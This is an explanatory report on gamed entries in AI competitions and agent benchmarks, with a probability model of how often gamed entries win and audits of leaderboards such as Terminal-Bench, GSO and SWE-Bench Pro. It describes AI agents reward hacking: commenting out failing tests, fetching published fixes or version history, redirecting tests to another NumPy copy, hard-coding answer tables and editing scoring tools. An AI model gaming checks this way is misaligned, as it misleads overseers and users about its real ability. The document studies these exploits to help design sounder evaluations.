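# Gamed entries in AI competitions and leaderboards: when rankings reward them and how to design against it

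## Competitions, reinforcement learning environments and gamed entries

AI competitions, hackathons and public benchmarks rank AI systems by score. For decades, organisers calculated the score by comparing a program's predictions with correct answers. Many contests now have systems perform tasks instead, such as repairing software, probing a server for weaknesses or playing a game, and a program checks the outcome and awards points. People use the points to award prizes and to decide which models to buy or fund. Some entries get part or all of their score from something other than the ability the organiser set out to measure. These are *gamed entries*, whether or not anyone intended this.

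### How an environment produces a score

An *environment* is a simulated or software world in which an *agent*, the AI system that takes the actions, attempts a task and receives a score. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give a common example in which the agent must fix a bug in a code repository. It gets a computer with the repository on it, tools for reading and editing files, and an instruction to make the unit tests pass. Unit tests are short programs that check whether code behaves as it should. When the agent stops, the *verifier* scores the attempt. Here the verifier is a program that runs the tests and awards, say, 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. In other environments it is an AI model that checks the answer against a list of criteria, or a person.

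In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. Its score also serves as the *reward*, so training makes actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers use the same environments for training and benchmarking. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

The reward in the bug example depends on passing tests, so an agent that switches off the failing check earns the same reward of 1 as an agent that repairs the code. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past evaluation records at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, they found models passing by commenting out checks in at least 0.2% of the logs. Training may make such behaviour more common.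 Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models, each made up of a model before and a model after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often.

### From scores to rankings

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a leaderboard that stays open to new entries for months or years. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line, ranks combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and files. In the table for version 2.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 69.7% with one harness and 66.1% with another, each plus or minus about 2.7 points. The comparison is fair only if every entry faces the same tasks under the same limits, a condition set out in Terminal-Bench's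 *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). According to the data company Snorkel AI, the verifier in version 2.0 checks only the final state of the container, the isolated software environment in which the agent worked, and not the commands the agent used to get there.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines a timed competition as a task with an objective scoring function that independent teams attempt in parallel within a set period. The usual format, familiar from the competition platform Kaggle, scores teams on a *holdout*, which is data, levels or tasks that the organiser keeps back from them. Scores on one part of the holdout appear on a *public leaderboard* that teams can see while they work. Scores on another part stay hidden until the end and form the *private leaderboard*, which decides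 who wins. In reinforcement learning contests, environments take the place of datasets (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024).

Hackathons run for days, and people usually pick the winners. According to Google's *Now anyone can host a global AI challenge*, Kaggle's hackathons for outside hosts have written project descriptions, a gallery, judges and prize pools of up to $10,000. In some hackathons, the entry is a reinforcement learning environment. The training company Scaler ran a 2026 event in which entrants had seven days to build one with tasks, verifiers and reward rules. A participant's notes on the *OpenEnv Challenge*, a similar contest, list storytelling among the criteria and a blog post as the main thing the panel grades. Such a ranking reflects what persuaded the judges, so an environment with a broken verifier could still rank well if its blog post is persuasive.

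### Four ways a score can mislead

Hamin and Edelman call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. This definition depends on the evaluator's intent. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, explicitly sets aside whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better, because the measurement is spoiled either way. This convention is sensible for deciding whether to believe a score, but an organiser ruling on an entry also needs to know who caused the problem, and there are four different answers.

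In *specification gaming*, which many authors call reward hacking, an agent satisfies its scoring rule as written but misses the rule's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known example, a game of hide-and-seek from 2020. Researchers put two teams of agents in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls, and rewarded one team for staying hidden and the other for finding them. The hiders got a head start. In early versions the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran backwards forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it.

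At first the agents showed the sort of ingenuity the researchers had hoped for. Hiders wedged blocks into doorways and locked them there, and seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. Then the agents found faults in the physics simulator. They could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so a seeker could climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into the corner at the right angle went through the wall and out of the game.

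The fault in that experiment was in the simulated world, but it can also be in the reward. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels of a dungeon and killed monsters for points, although the goal of the game is to retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. They stayed within the game's mechanics, but game score was a poor measure of progress. Nobody cheated in either case. The training procedure found the highest-scoring behaviour that the designers had left available. Dharna and colleagues are reluctant to blame designers much, since experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes. In a contest, though, only the organiser can close them, and an entrant who notices a loophole and doesn't report it shares the responsibility.

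*Developer cheating* is cheating by the competitor. Terminal-Bench uses the word "cheating" for a submitter who alters the benchmark to an agent's advantage or gives the agent task-specific information. Its maintainers removed one entry, OB-1, whose developer had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent program. They also removed an entry that included each task's test folder, which its developer said had happened by accident while converting some code. The score was worthless either way, but intent affects what penalty the competitor deserves, and the maintainers invited that team to resubmit.

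*Leakage* occurs when an entry has information that it would not have if the test were sound, and it is usually the fault of whoever prepared the test. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle competition on detecting signals in radio telescope data, where the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct label and left the timestamps in place, so competitors could predict the answer from a file's date. Agent benchmarks can also leak. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found all four of the agent benchmarks it used open to abuse, either because the version history left in the task files contained the solution or because reference solutions were on the web.

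Leakage and specification gaming often occur together. CAISI's reviewers found agents searching the internet for published walkthroughs of challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. NIST reports that the agents sometimes retrieved the secret answer directly. CAISI classifies this as contamination, while Terminal-Bench calls the same behaviour reward hacking. Both descriptions are right, because the answers were accessible and the agents used them.

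*Adaptive overfitting* happens when a competitor submits repeatedly, keeps whatever raises the returned score, and gradually fits the chance features of one particular holdout. It requires no bug or leaked file. The organisers of ImageNet (2015), an image recognition contest, reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 47. Testing many slight variants let the team pick whichever happened to score best and use the test data to guide its research. Baidu's team was responsible for breaking the limit, and apologised. But *The Ladder* (2015) points out that honest competitors can also begin to overfit if they can score entries repeatedly. The organiser decides how many scores to return and how precisely, and so is partly responsible for overfitting even when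 everybody obeys the rules.

### Why an exploit outlasts a lucky score

Suppose an agent can solve 60% of tasks of a certain type. On a set of 100, it will occasionally score 70 because of which tasks happened to be drawn, but its expected score on another 100 tasks of the same type is still 60. Now suppose a different agent has found that the verifier accepts anything once a certain file is gone. It scores 100 on the original tasks and will very probably score 100 on new ones, because the same verifier checks them.

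Box surfing depends on how the simulator handles forces, so rearranging the boxes and walls doesn't remove the exploit. In software benchmarks, one harness typically runs every task, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that a single exploit can work on nearly all of a benchmark's tasks.

An ordinary holdout protects against scores that depend on particular tasks. It works well against luck, adaptive overfitting (provided the holdout gave no feedback) and competitors who stored the answers to earlier questions. It is less reliable against leakage. Memorised answers don't help with new questions, but if the organiser prepared the private and public files with the same careless process, timestamps can reveal the answers to both. A holdout may do nothing against an exploit of the simulator's physics or the verifier, and a second good score can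 be mistaken for evidence that the first was legitimate.

An exploit is exposed when the part of the environment it relies on changes. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent learned to move in ways that, in some runs, kept the monsters from ever shooting a fireball, and that could extinguish fireballs that had begun to form. Further rounds inside the imitation would have kept rewarding these movements, but a policy that relies on them fails in the real game, where they have no such effect.

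An exploit in this sense need not look like misconduct. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, point out that ordinary searching, caching or file access can comply with every rule and still invalidate a score, while a suspicious action that never affects the result leaves the score intact. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts exploit attempts for a different purpose. It records an attempt only when the agent's commands themselves show the intent, and it includes attempts that failed or that the agent later undid. The rate of attempted exploits is evidence about how agents behave, but it does not measure how many points a leaderboard is off by, so the two figures are not comparable.

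### The dispute over what rankings measure

Sculley and colleagues, who wrote as Kaggle staff and so have a stake in the matter, argue that competitions are the most rigorous evaluation available for generative AI, because many teams face a new task at the same time under rules refined over years of catching cheats. Benchmark auditors are more suspicious. Wang and colleagues argue that a high score mixes problem-solving with exploitation of the evaluator, and that leaderboard readers have no principled way to separate the two. These views are closer than they seem, since the auditors have mostly examined published agent benchmarks, and Sculley and colleagues also consider a static benchmark compromised once it is published. It remains unclear whether a competition's precautions are still sufficient when entries act in an environment instead of predicting labels.

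In Kaggle's defence, research cited by Sculley and colleagues shows that public leaderboards on Kaggle predicted the private ranking remarkably well. This is good evidence against widespread adaptive overfitting but weak evidence against exploits, because an exploit that works on both halves of a holdout will produce the same agreement. Kaggle's case would be stronger if winners kept their places when someone independent rebuilt the environment, and if reviews of their *trajectories*, the full records of what the agents did, found little gaming.

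To make their case, the auditors need to compare scores with and without the shortcut. Shao and colleagues define the gap as *G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>, where the first term is the score an entry obtained through the shortcut and the second is its score on the same task with the shortcut closed. Large gaps among the leading entries would show that much of their scores came from gaming. Whether the ranking is also wrong depends on how the gaps differ between entries. If every entry gained ten points from the same loophole, the order would stay the same. According to NIST, loopholes penalise the models that stick more closely to the intent of their instructions, which is a reason to doubt that the gains would be so even.

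## Calculating how often a gamed entry will win

If 3% of the entries in a contest are gamed, we should expect more than 3% of winners to be gamed, because organisers pick the highest score and an exploit that adds points makes an entry more likely to have it. A small model shows how large the effect is.

### The model

Suppose *N* entrants submit one entry each. Honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each entrant has an independent 3% chance of gaming, and a gamed entry scores exactly 3. About one honest entry in 740 scores higher than that. The 3% is an assumption, but it is close to the rate found in contests to write fast code for graphics chips. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, counted 3.45% of submissions to those contests as hacked.

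A gamed entry wins if the field contains at least one and no honest entry scores above 3. Let *q* = 0.00135 be the probability that an honest entry scores above 3. A given entrant is both honest and above 3 with probability 0.97*q*, so the chance that nobody in the field is both is (1 − 0.97*q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This includes contests in which everybody was honest and nobody passed 3, which have probability (0.97(1 − *q*))<sup>*N*</sup>. Subtracting them gives the probability that the winner is gamed:

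*P* = (1 − 0.97*q*)<sup>*N*</sup> − (0.97(1 − *q*))<sup>*N*</sup>

For 10 entrants this is 0.987 − 0.728, or about 26%. For 100 it is 0.877 − 0.042, about 84%. For 1,000 the second term is practically zero and the first is 0.27, so the answer is 27%.

The share rises at first because small fields often contain no gamed entry. The chance that all entrants are honest is 74% with 10 entrants and only 5% with 100. The share later falls because very large fields often contain an honest entry that beats every gamed one. With 1,000 entrants, the chance of this is 73%, even though 30 entries are gamed on average. The share peaks at about 105 entrants, so a contest with 100 is almost the worst case for this exploit. An exploit that raises scores more also does well in larger fields. If gamed entries scored 4, they would still win 97% of contests with 1,000 entrants, but at a score of 2 they would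 win only 10% of contests with 100.

If gaming yields the maximum possible score, no honest entry can outscore a gamed one. Ignoring ties, the share of competitions won by a gamed entry is then 1 − 0.97<sup>*N*</sup>, which always rises with the number of entrants, *N*. It is 26% for 10 entrants, 95% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. This version of the calculation fits a benchmark whose verifier awards full marks to any agent that disables the check.

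The model also gives the winner's expected ability. Suppose honest scores measure ability perfectly and people who game have average ability, which is 0 on this scale. If nobody gamed, the winner's ability would average 1.5 in a field of 10, 2.5 in a field of 100 and 3.2 in a field of 1,000. With gamed entries scoring 3, those averages would fall to 1.1, 0.5 and 2.5. Expanding such a contest from 10 entrants to 100 would, on average, produce a worse winner.

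### Small bonuses and imperfect reviews

Many exploits add a few points to an otherwise ordinary score. Suppose gaming adds half a standard deviation, so that gamed scores are normal with mean 0.5. A gamed entry is then exp(0.5*s* − 0.125) times as likely as an honest one to get a score of *s*. For *s* = 2.5, roughly the average best score among 100 honest entries, this ratio is 3.08. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 97 by 3.08 gives a gamed share of 8.7%, compared with 3% in the whole field. At a score of 3.5, the share is about 14%. Most high-scoring entries are still honest in this case, and scores alone are not enough to identify the gamed ones.

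If exploits again score 3, but a reviewer has a 90% chance of removing each gamed entry before the ranking, the second term of the formula becomes (1 − 0.97*q* − 0.003)<sup>*N*</sup>, because each entrant now has a 0.3% chance of being a gamed entry that survives review. In a field of 100, the share of gamed winners falls from 84% to 23%.

| Entrants | Gamed entries score 3 | After removing 90% of them | Gamed entries get the maximum | After removing 90% of them |
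|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | 23% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 26% | 100% | 95% |

In a field of 1,000, the same review barely lowers the chance that a gamed entry wins. About three of the 30 gamed entries get through, and one is enough to win if no honest entry scores above 3. To cut the chance of a gamed win from 27% to 5%, the reviewer would have to remove 99.3% of gamed entries.

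### Luck and the optimizer's curse

Winning entries tend to be overrated even when nobody games the ranking. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if people make unbiased estimates of the value of several options and choose the highest, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This happens because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error was in its favour. In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

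Adding tasks of the same kind is a poor response to suspected gaming. This usual remedy makes luck matter less, but an exploit, unlike a lucky score, usually still works when the tasks change. Suppose that half the variance of honest scores in the model comes from luck. If the organiser added enough tasks to eliminate luck, the standard deviation of honest scores would shrink to 0.71, and a score of 3 would be more than four standard deviations above the mean. In a field of 1,000, the gamed share would rise from 27% to 99%. The longer test would rank the honest entries more accurately, but it would also remove the lucky scores that used to beat the exploit.

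### Which kind of Goodhart's law this is

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the *regressional* variant, which is closely related to the optimizer's curse, a score equals ability plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects favourable noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.

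In the *extremal* variant, the measure relates to the goal differently at extreme values. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The model has an abrupt change of this kind, since an entry at 2.9 is certainly honest and an entry at exactly 3 is almost certainly gamed. The second tier can therefore be better than the top. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes such a reversal in pop music, without any cheating. Among 8,297 acts in the US charts, those with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single, and the best predicted follow-ups came from acts that had charted between 22nd and 30th.

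The *causal* variant covers interventions that change the measure but not the goal, such as a teacher raising pupils' marks without teaching them anything. The *adversarial* variant involves another person with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. An entrant who edits the file that computes the score in order to win the prize combines both variants.

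An entrant can also submit a gamed entry unintentionally, just by training a thousand policies and selecting the highest scorer without knowing that it relies on a fault in the simulator. Penalties may discourage the person who edits the file but have little effect on an entrant who doesn't know about the fault.

The damage depends on how far the score can depart from what it is supposed to measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of this discrepancy's distribution is critical, and that optimising the measure can harm the goal when the tail is long. The model illustrates this more crudely, since an exploit that always scores 3 eventually loses to an honest entry if the field grows large enough, whereas one that earns the maximum never does.

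### Prizes and the incentive to game

The calculations so far use a gaming rate of 3%. If the rate doubled to 6%, gamed entries would win 46% of contests with 10 entrants, up from 26%. With 100 entrants, their share of wins would rise only from 84% to 88%, because a field that large nearly always contains a gamed entry even at 3%. A higher gaming rate therefore harms small contests most.

A large first prize is one such thing. Economists call contests that pay by order of finish, not by margin, *rank-order tournaments*. Stowe and Gilpatric (2010) point out in *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* that a small increase in output can greatly change a contestant's payoff in such contests. Suppose 100 equally able entrants compete and the winner takes the whole purse. An honest entrant has a 1% chance of winning, so their expected winnings are 1% of the purse. If only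 one entrant has an exploit that scores 3, they win with probability 87%, so gaming raises their expected winnings by 86% of the purse. If the organiser instead splits the purse equally among the top ten, the gamer is almost certain to get a tenth of it, and the gain from gaming falls to 9% of the purse.

Disqualification is a weak deterrent in the winner-take-all version, since an honest entrant has only a 1% chance of winning to lose. If audits always expose gaming and the only punishment is losing the prize, gaming is worthwhile until the organiser audits about 99% of entries. If the gamer also suffers a penalty equal in value to the prize, auditing 46% is enough. Using a formal model of doping, Ryvkin (2013) similarly found that penalties are crucial in large tournaments because they reduce how often the organiser must test, according to the literature review in *Does joint liability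 reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025). Relying on severe penalties calls for some caution, though, because Stowe and Gilpatric cite experiments in which contestants responded more to the probability of an audit than to the size of the penalty.

The temptation to cheat also depends on what rivals do. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Curry and Mongrain, 2009) shows that a contest can therefore have several equilibria, so the same rules might sustain either widespread honesty or widespread cheating. The paper finds that this problem shrinks if the organiser gives a disqualified winner's prize to the best honest contestant, which raises the value of staying honest. It also finds that second prizes make cheating easier to deter.

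Stowe and Gilpatric found that when an audit budget is too small to stop all cheating in a two-player contest, auditing both players at the same time deters more cheating than auditing each separately at random. With separate audits, a cheat may win by default because only a cheating rival is caught. Joint audits remove that possibility. Gilpatric (2011) reached the same conclusion for evenly matched players who choose both how hard to work and whether to cheat. When one player is ahead, the one behind usually has the stronger motive to cheat, but sometimes the leader is more likely to cheat, to protect the lead.

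Many entries in AI contests come from companies, where the person who builds an entry may not gain the most from its rank. Wu and Bayer modelled teams of a contestant and a manager who both influence the decision to cheat. In their laboratory experiment, making the manager pay part of the fine reduced cheating when fines were high. It did not increase cheating when fines were low, although their theory predicted that it would because the contestant would bear less of the risk.

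Experiments also support the claim about prizes. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, had 119 students search number grids for pairs that add up to 10 and report how many grids they had solved, with no prospect of being caught lying. Under a piece rate of one Australian dollar per grid, 45% exaggerated. In a two-person tournament that paid only the student who reported more, at two dollars per grid, 63% did. Students then chose between the two schemes, and the more dishonest ones chose the tournament more often. Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2014), in *Honesty in tournaments*, had participants report die rolls and found more honesty when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes was small. These were students playing for small sums, and a company with a reputation to protect may behave differently. But the results suggest that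 a large first prize tempts entrants to cheat and attracts more people willing to do so.

### Copying the leader

Gaming can also spread among people who have no wish to cheat. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models laboratories that never cheat but whose methods vary in rigour. Sloppier methods yield more publishable results, and laboratories that publish more have their methods copied more often. Over time, methods get worse and false discoveries increase. Replication by other laboratories slows the decline but does not stop it.

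A leaderboard that publishes its entries makes copying especially easy. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 contests run by the software company MathWorks, where everybody could see each entry's score and see and reuse its code. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the current leader, on a scale where 1 means identical. Of the entries that took the lead, 91% had a similarity above 0.5 to the leader they replaced. The prizes were nominal, such as a T-shirt, so copying can be this common even without large prizes.

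Copying the winner is an efficient way to improve honest code, but it spreads an exploit just as efficiently. Suppose that after one round of the model with 100 entrants, half of the next round's entrants copy the winner, including any exploit, and the rest game at the old rate. In the 84% of contests with a gamed winner, the gaming rate then rises from 3% to about 52%. AI agents copy in this way too. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which they copied invalid high-scoring ideas.

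### Search by AI agents

An agent that writes and tests variants automatically may find an exploit because it tries so many. If each variant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an exploit, somebody who tries 30 variants has a 3% chance of finding at least one, which matches the rate in the model, and somebody whose agent tries 1,000 has a 63% chance. The second entrant is no less honest than the first, but will usually keep the exploit if they keep whichever variant scores highest. Real variants are not independent draws, since an agent may pursue one idea for hours, so these figures show only that trying more variants makes finding an exploit more likely. But a gaming rate measured when people wrote every variant by hand is probably too low for a contest in which agents do the searching.

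### What the model leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is the correlation between exploits. Entrants share harnesses, read the same forums and use the same few models, so they tend to find the same loophole or none. Suppose one contest in ten has a loophole that 30% of entrants use, and the other nine have no gaming. The average rate is still 3%, but with 100 entrants per contest, gamed entries win only 9% of contests instead of 84%, because they are concentrated in a tenth of the contests, where they win 91% of the time. The formula therefore cannot simply use a gaming rate averaged across many contests.

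Reviews are also correlated. The 23% in the table holds only if the reviewer misses each gamed entry independently. If all the gamed entries in a contest use the same exploit, the reviewer may recognise all of them or none. If the reviewer has a 90% chance of recognising the exploit, the share of gamed winners falls to about 8%, but review provides no protection in the contests where the reviewer misses it.

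Teams can often submit more than once. Suppose 100 teams make ten attempts each, 3% of teams game, and an honest team's attempts differ only by luck. The honest teams then have about 970 chances to pass 3, and the gamed share falls from 84% to 26%. The ranking is hardly better, because most of the honest winners owe their place to one lucky attempt. If a team's attempts all score about the same, the extra ones change little.

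Finally, the model assumes that every honest entry has the same spread of possible scores. In a model by James March, which Liu and Tsay summarise, some competitors' results vary more than others', and in a very large field the most variable competitor is likely to win, whatever its average. An organiser who removed every gamed entry could therefore still give first prize to an erratic one.

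## What audits found at the top of agent leaderboards

Auditors have found gamed entries in first place on more than one agent leaderboard, as the selection model predicts. But showing that leaders are gamed more often than other entries also requires the rate of gaming further down the table. Few audits report that rate, and their results conflict.

### The Meerkat audit

In April 2026, Stein and colleagues published an audit of agent benchmarks made with a tool called Meerkat. Many automatic audits show a judge model one trajectory at a time. Meerkat first groups similar trajectories, and an AI agent then searches the groups for a violation the auditor has described in ordinary language, looking more closely where it finds signs of one. Grouping helps because some gaming is hard to see in a single run. An agent that opens a notes file before starting work looks normal, but if the notes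 contain the right answer in run after run, the auditor has reason to check who wrote them.

The audit found that the top three submissions to Terminal-Bench 2 had received answers or test files. The same was true of the top agent in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's (HAL) USACO ranking, which uses programming olympiad problems. When Stein and colleagues rescored a leading Terminal-Bench entry, its score fell from 81.8% to about 71.7%, and its rank fell from first to fourteenth.

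A ten-point drop can move an entry down many places because scores near the top are close together. In February 2026, the developer Simon Willison posted an analysis of 27 submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0, most of which had made five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 in total. The top four were within 2.5 points of each other. The leader scored 77.3% and would have ranked ninth with ten points fewer. For a submission with 445 attempts, ten points is about 45 passes.

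In their statement, the Terminal-Bench maintainers identify the entry that included the test folders as Pilot, from a developer called QuantFlow. Another entry, ForgeCode, begins each task by writing a file of instructions for itself. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers list ForgeCode under cheating, but they applied their penalty for reward hacking, setting the affected runs to zero without removing the entry. The case is hard to classify because the developer built the step that writes the file, but the agent put the answer in it.

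OpenBlock, the developer of OB-1 (the entry with encrypted solutions), had earlier changed the time limits in an OB-1 submission to the first version of the benchmark. It said it had not known this was cheating, and soon resubmitted. It later apologised publicly for the encrypted solutions.

Stein and colleagues have since corrected their counts, so their totals deserve more caution than the individual cases. The cases show that a reader who picked the top entry on a respected leaderboard could have got one whose score was inflated by ten points, but they don't show how common this was among mid-ranked entries.

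### Rates across all attempts

Other audits start from a model's attempts instead of a leaderboard's winners. Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had reward-hacked in 30.4% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and notes that the gap may exist because agents could see the scoring function in RE-Bench. Because the two rates differ more than fortyfold, neither can be treated as o3's overall rate of gaming.

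In an audit of GSO, a benchmark that tests how well agents can make real code run faster, the rate of gaming depended on which hacks were counted. GSO's maintainers gave GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution, the agent's solution and a list of criteria, asked it several times whether the agent had gamed the task, and took the majority answer. They also checked hundreds of the flagged cases by hand. On average, about 30% of a model's attempts were hacks. Only 18% of attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests, and 1% to 5% were hacks that passed the tests and reached 95% of the expert's speedup, as required to earn credit.

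One of o3's hacks added a file that Python runs at start-up. The file made the tests load a different copy of NumPy from the one o3 was supposed to improve. GPT-5 sped up an exponential function for one number format by storing all 65,536 possible answers in a table.

The last of those rates, though small, was enough to reorder the leaderboard. When GSO's maintainers removed credit for hacks, o3 fell from second to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. This is some of the best evidence that gaming distorts rankings, because the maintainers adjusted the whole table, not just the winner. But models in the middle fell about as far as those near the top, so the result gives little support to the idea that gaming is concentrated among leaders.

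Newer audits have used still other denominators. According to Luo and colleagues, the coding company Cursor examined 731 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the agent had looked up the published fix in 57% of them and searched the version history in 9%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) counted recorded passes. To clear all four of its checks, a pass had to be reproducible with the benchmark's own grader, the answer had to come from work visible in the trajectory, the agent could not have made a seriously false claim of success, and repeated runs had to give a similar score. Only 22.6% of 84 passes on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark and 42.2% of 180 on Terminal-Bench cleared all four.

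The other 57.8% of Terminal-Bench passes failed the check mainly because of instability, meaning the agent got inconsistent results when it retried the task. An honest agent that solves a task three times in five would also fail, so 57.8% should not be read as the share of passes that were gamed.

The choice of denominator can decide whether leaders look better or worse than other entries. In Willison's data, the first-place entry passed 344 of its 445 attempts and the last-place entry passed 121. Suppose each had ten gamed passes. Per attempt, their rates would be the same, 2.2%. Per pass, the leader's rate would be 2.9% and the last-place entry's 8.3%, because the weaker entry has fewer honest passes. Per entry, the rate would be 100% for both, since each contains some gaming. The 3.45% that Baslak and colleagues found in contests to write fast code was a share of submissions, so it must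 be converted before it can be compared with any of these rates.

### Audits that reach the lower ranks

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI collected 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks. One judge model labelled each pass, and a second tried to overturn the label. They called a pass *unearned* if it did not reflect the ability the task was meant to test, and a *violation* if there was also evidence of a specific exploit, intent, and relevance to the grade. Two of the researchers separately labelled 39 trajectories and agreed on 31, which shows that people also find these cases difficult. The judge models' labels matched theirs on all 31.

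Their figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1 compare seven models at different ranks, each of which attempted all 89 tasks once. The last column below subtracts every unearned pass, whether or not it was a violation.

| Model | Tasks passed | Violations | Other unearned passes | Passes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 1 | 2 | 81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
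| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | 11 | 0 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 4 | 0 | 76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74 | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

On this benchmark, the top three models had a lower rate of unearned passes (nine out of 251, or 3.6%) than the other four (19 out of 308, or 6.2%). More than half of those 19 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which drops from fourth place to sixth. However, the sample is small, and the trajectories came from evaluation runs that Scale AI had kept, with different harnesses and network access, rather than from competitors' submissions.

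On SWE-Bench Pro, however, the same audit found that subtracting violations reversed the order of two pairs of models. The benchmark is a set of software repair tasks, and many agents could read the official fix in the version history. Claude Fable 5 passed 52 of 70 tasks and its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 36, but 39 of Fable 5's passes were violations, compared with four of Fable 5.1's. Subtracting them leaves 13 and 32. On a separate sample of 104 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all of them and GPT-6 Astra passed 96, but subtracting violations leaves 31 and 92.

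The model predicts these reversals when an exploit earns full marks. Even here, rank and gaming are only loosely related, because the older GPT-5.1 Codex also passed all 104 tasks and had only two violations. Another 29 of its passes were unearned, but there wasn't enough evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited anything.

Subtracting a gamed pass assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which is often too harsh. Among tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had passed, Luo and colleagues found 24 on which Fable 5 had violations. Fable 5.1 solved at least 20 of them legitimately, and Fable 5 might have solved some too if the fix had not been available. The corrected scores are therefore lower bounds, and finding the true scores would require new runs with the shortcut closed.

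NIST warns that cheating could become a larger problem if more capable models also get better at finding ways to cheat. That would tend to put more gaming at the top of leaderboards. The SWE-Bench Pro results fit this pattern at first, with violations on matched tasks rising from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because the newest models may have run in configurations where the version history or the internet was harder to reach.

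*OWE-Bench* has the most even coverage, with 14 models each run eight times on 26 engineering tasks. It used judge models to read all 2,912 trials, checked every finding by hand, and found exploit attempts in 38 trials (1.3%). Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked eighth, had the highest rate, at 5.3%. Only eight of the attempts earned any points. Setting those scores to zero changed no ranks and lowered any model's average by at most 0.13 points.

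This is partly because exploits had little chance of working on this benchmark. Argon wrote shortcuts specifically for the public test functions in seven trials, and all seven failed hidden checks. Inkling, the model in last place, edited the tool that collects an agent's changes, but the verifier used its own clean copy of the code. Attempts at this rate might have affected the ranking on a benchmark with weaker defences.

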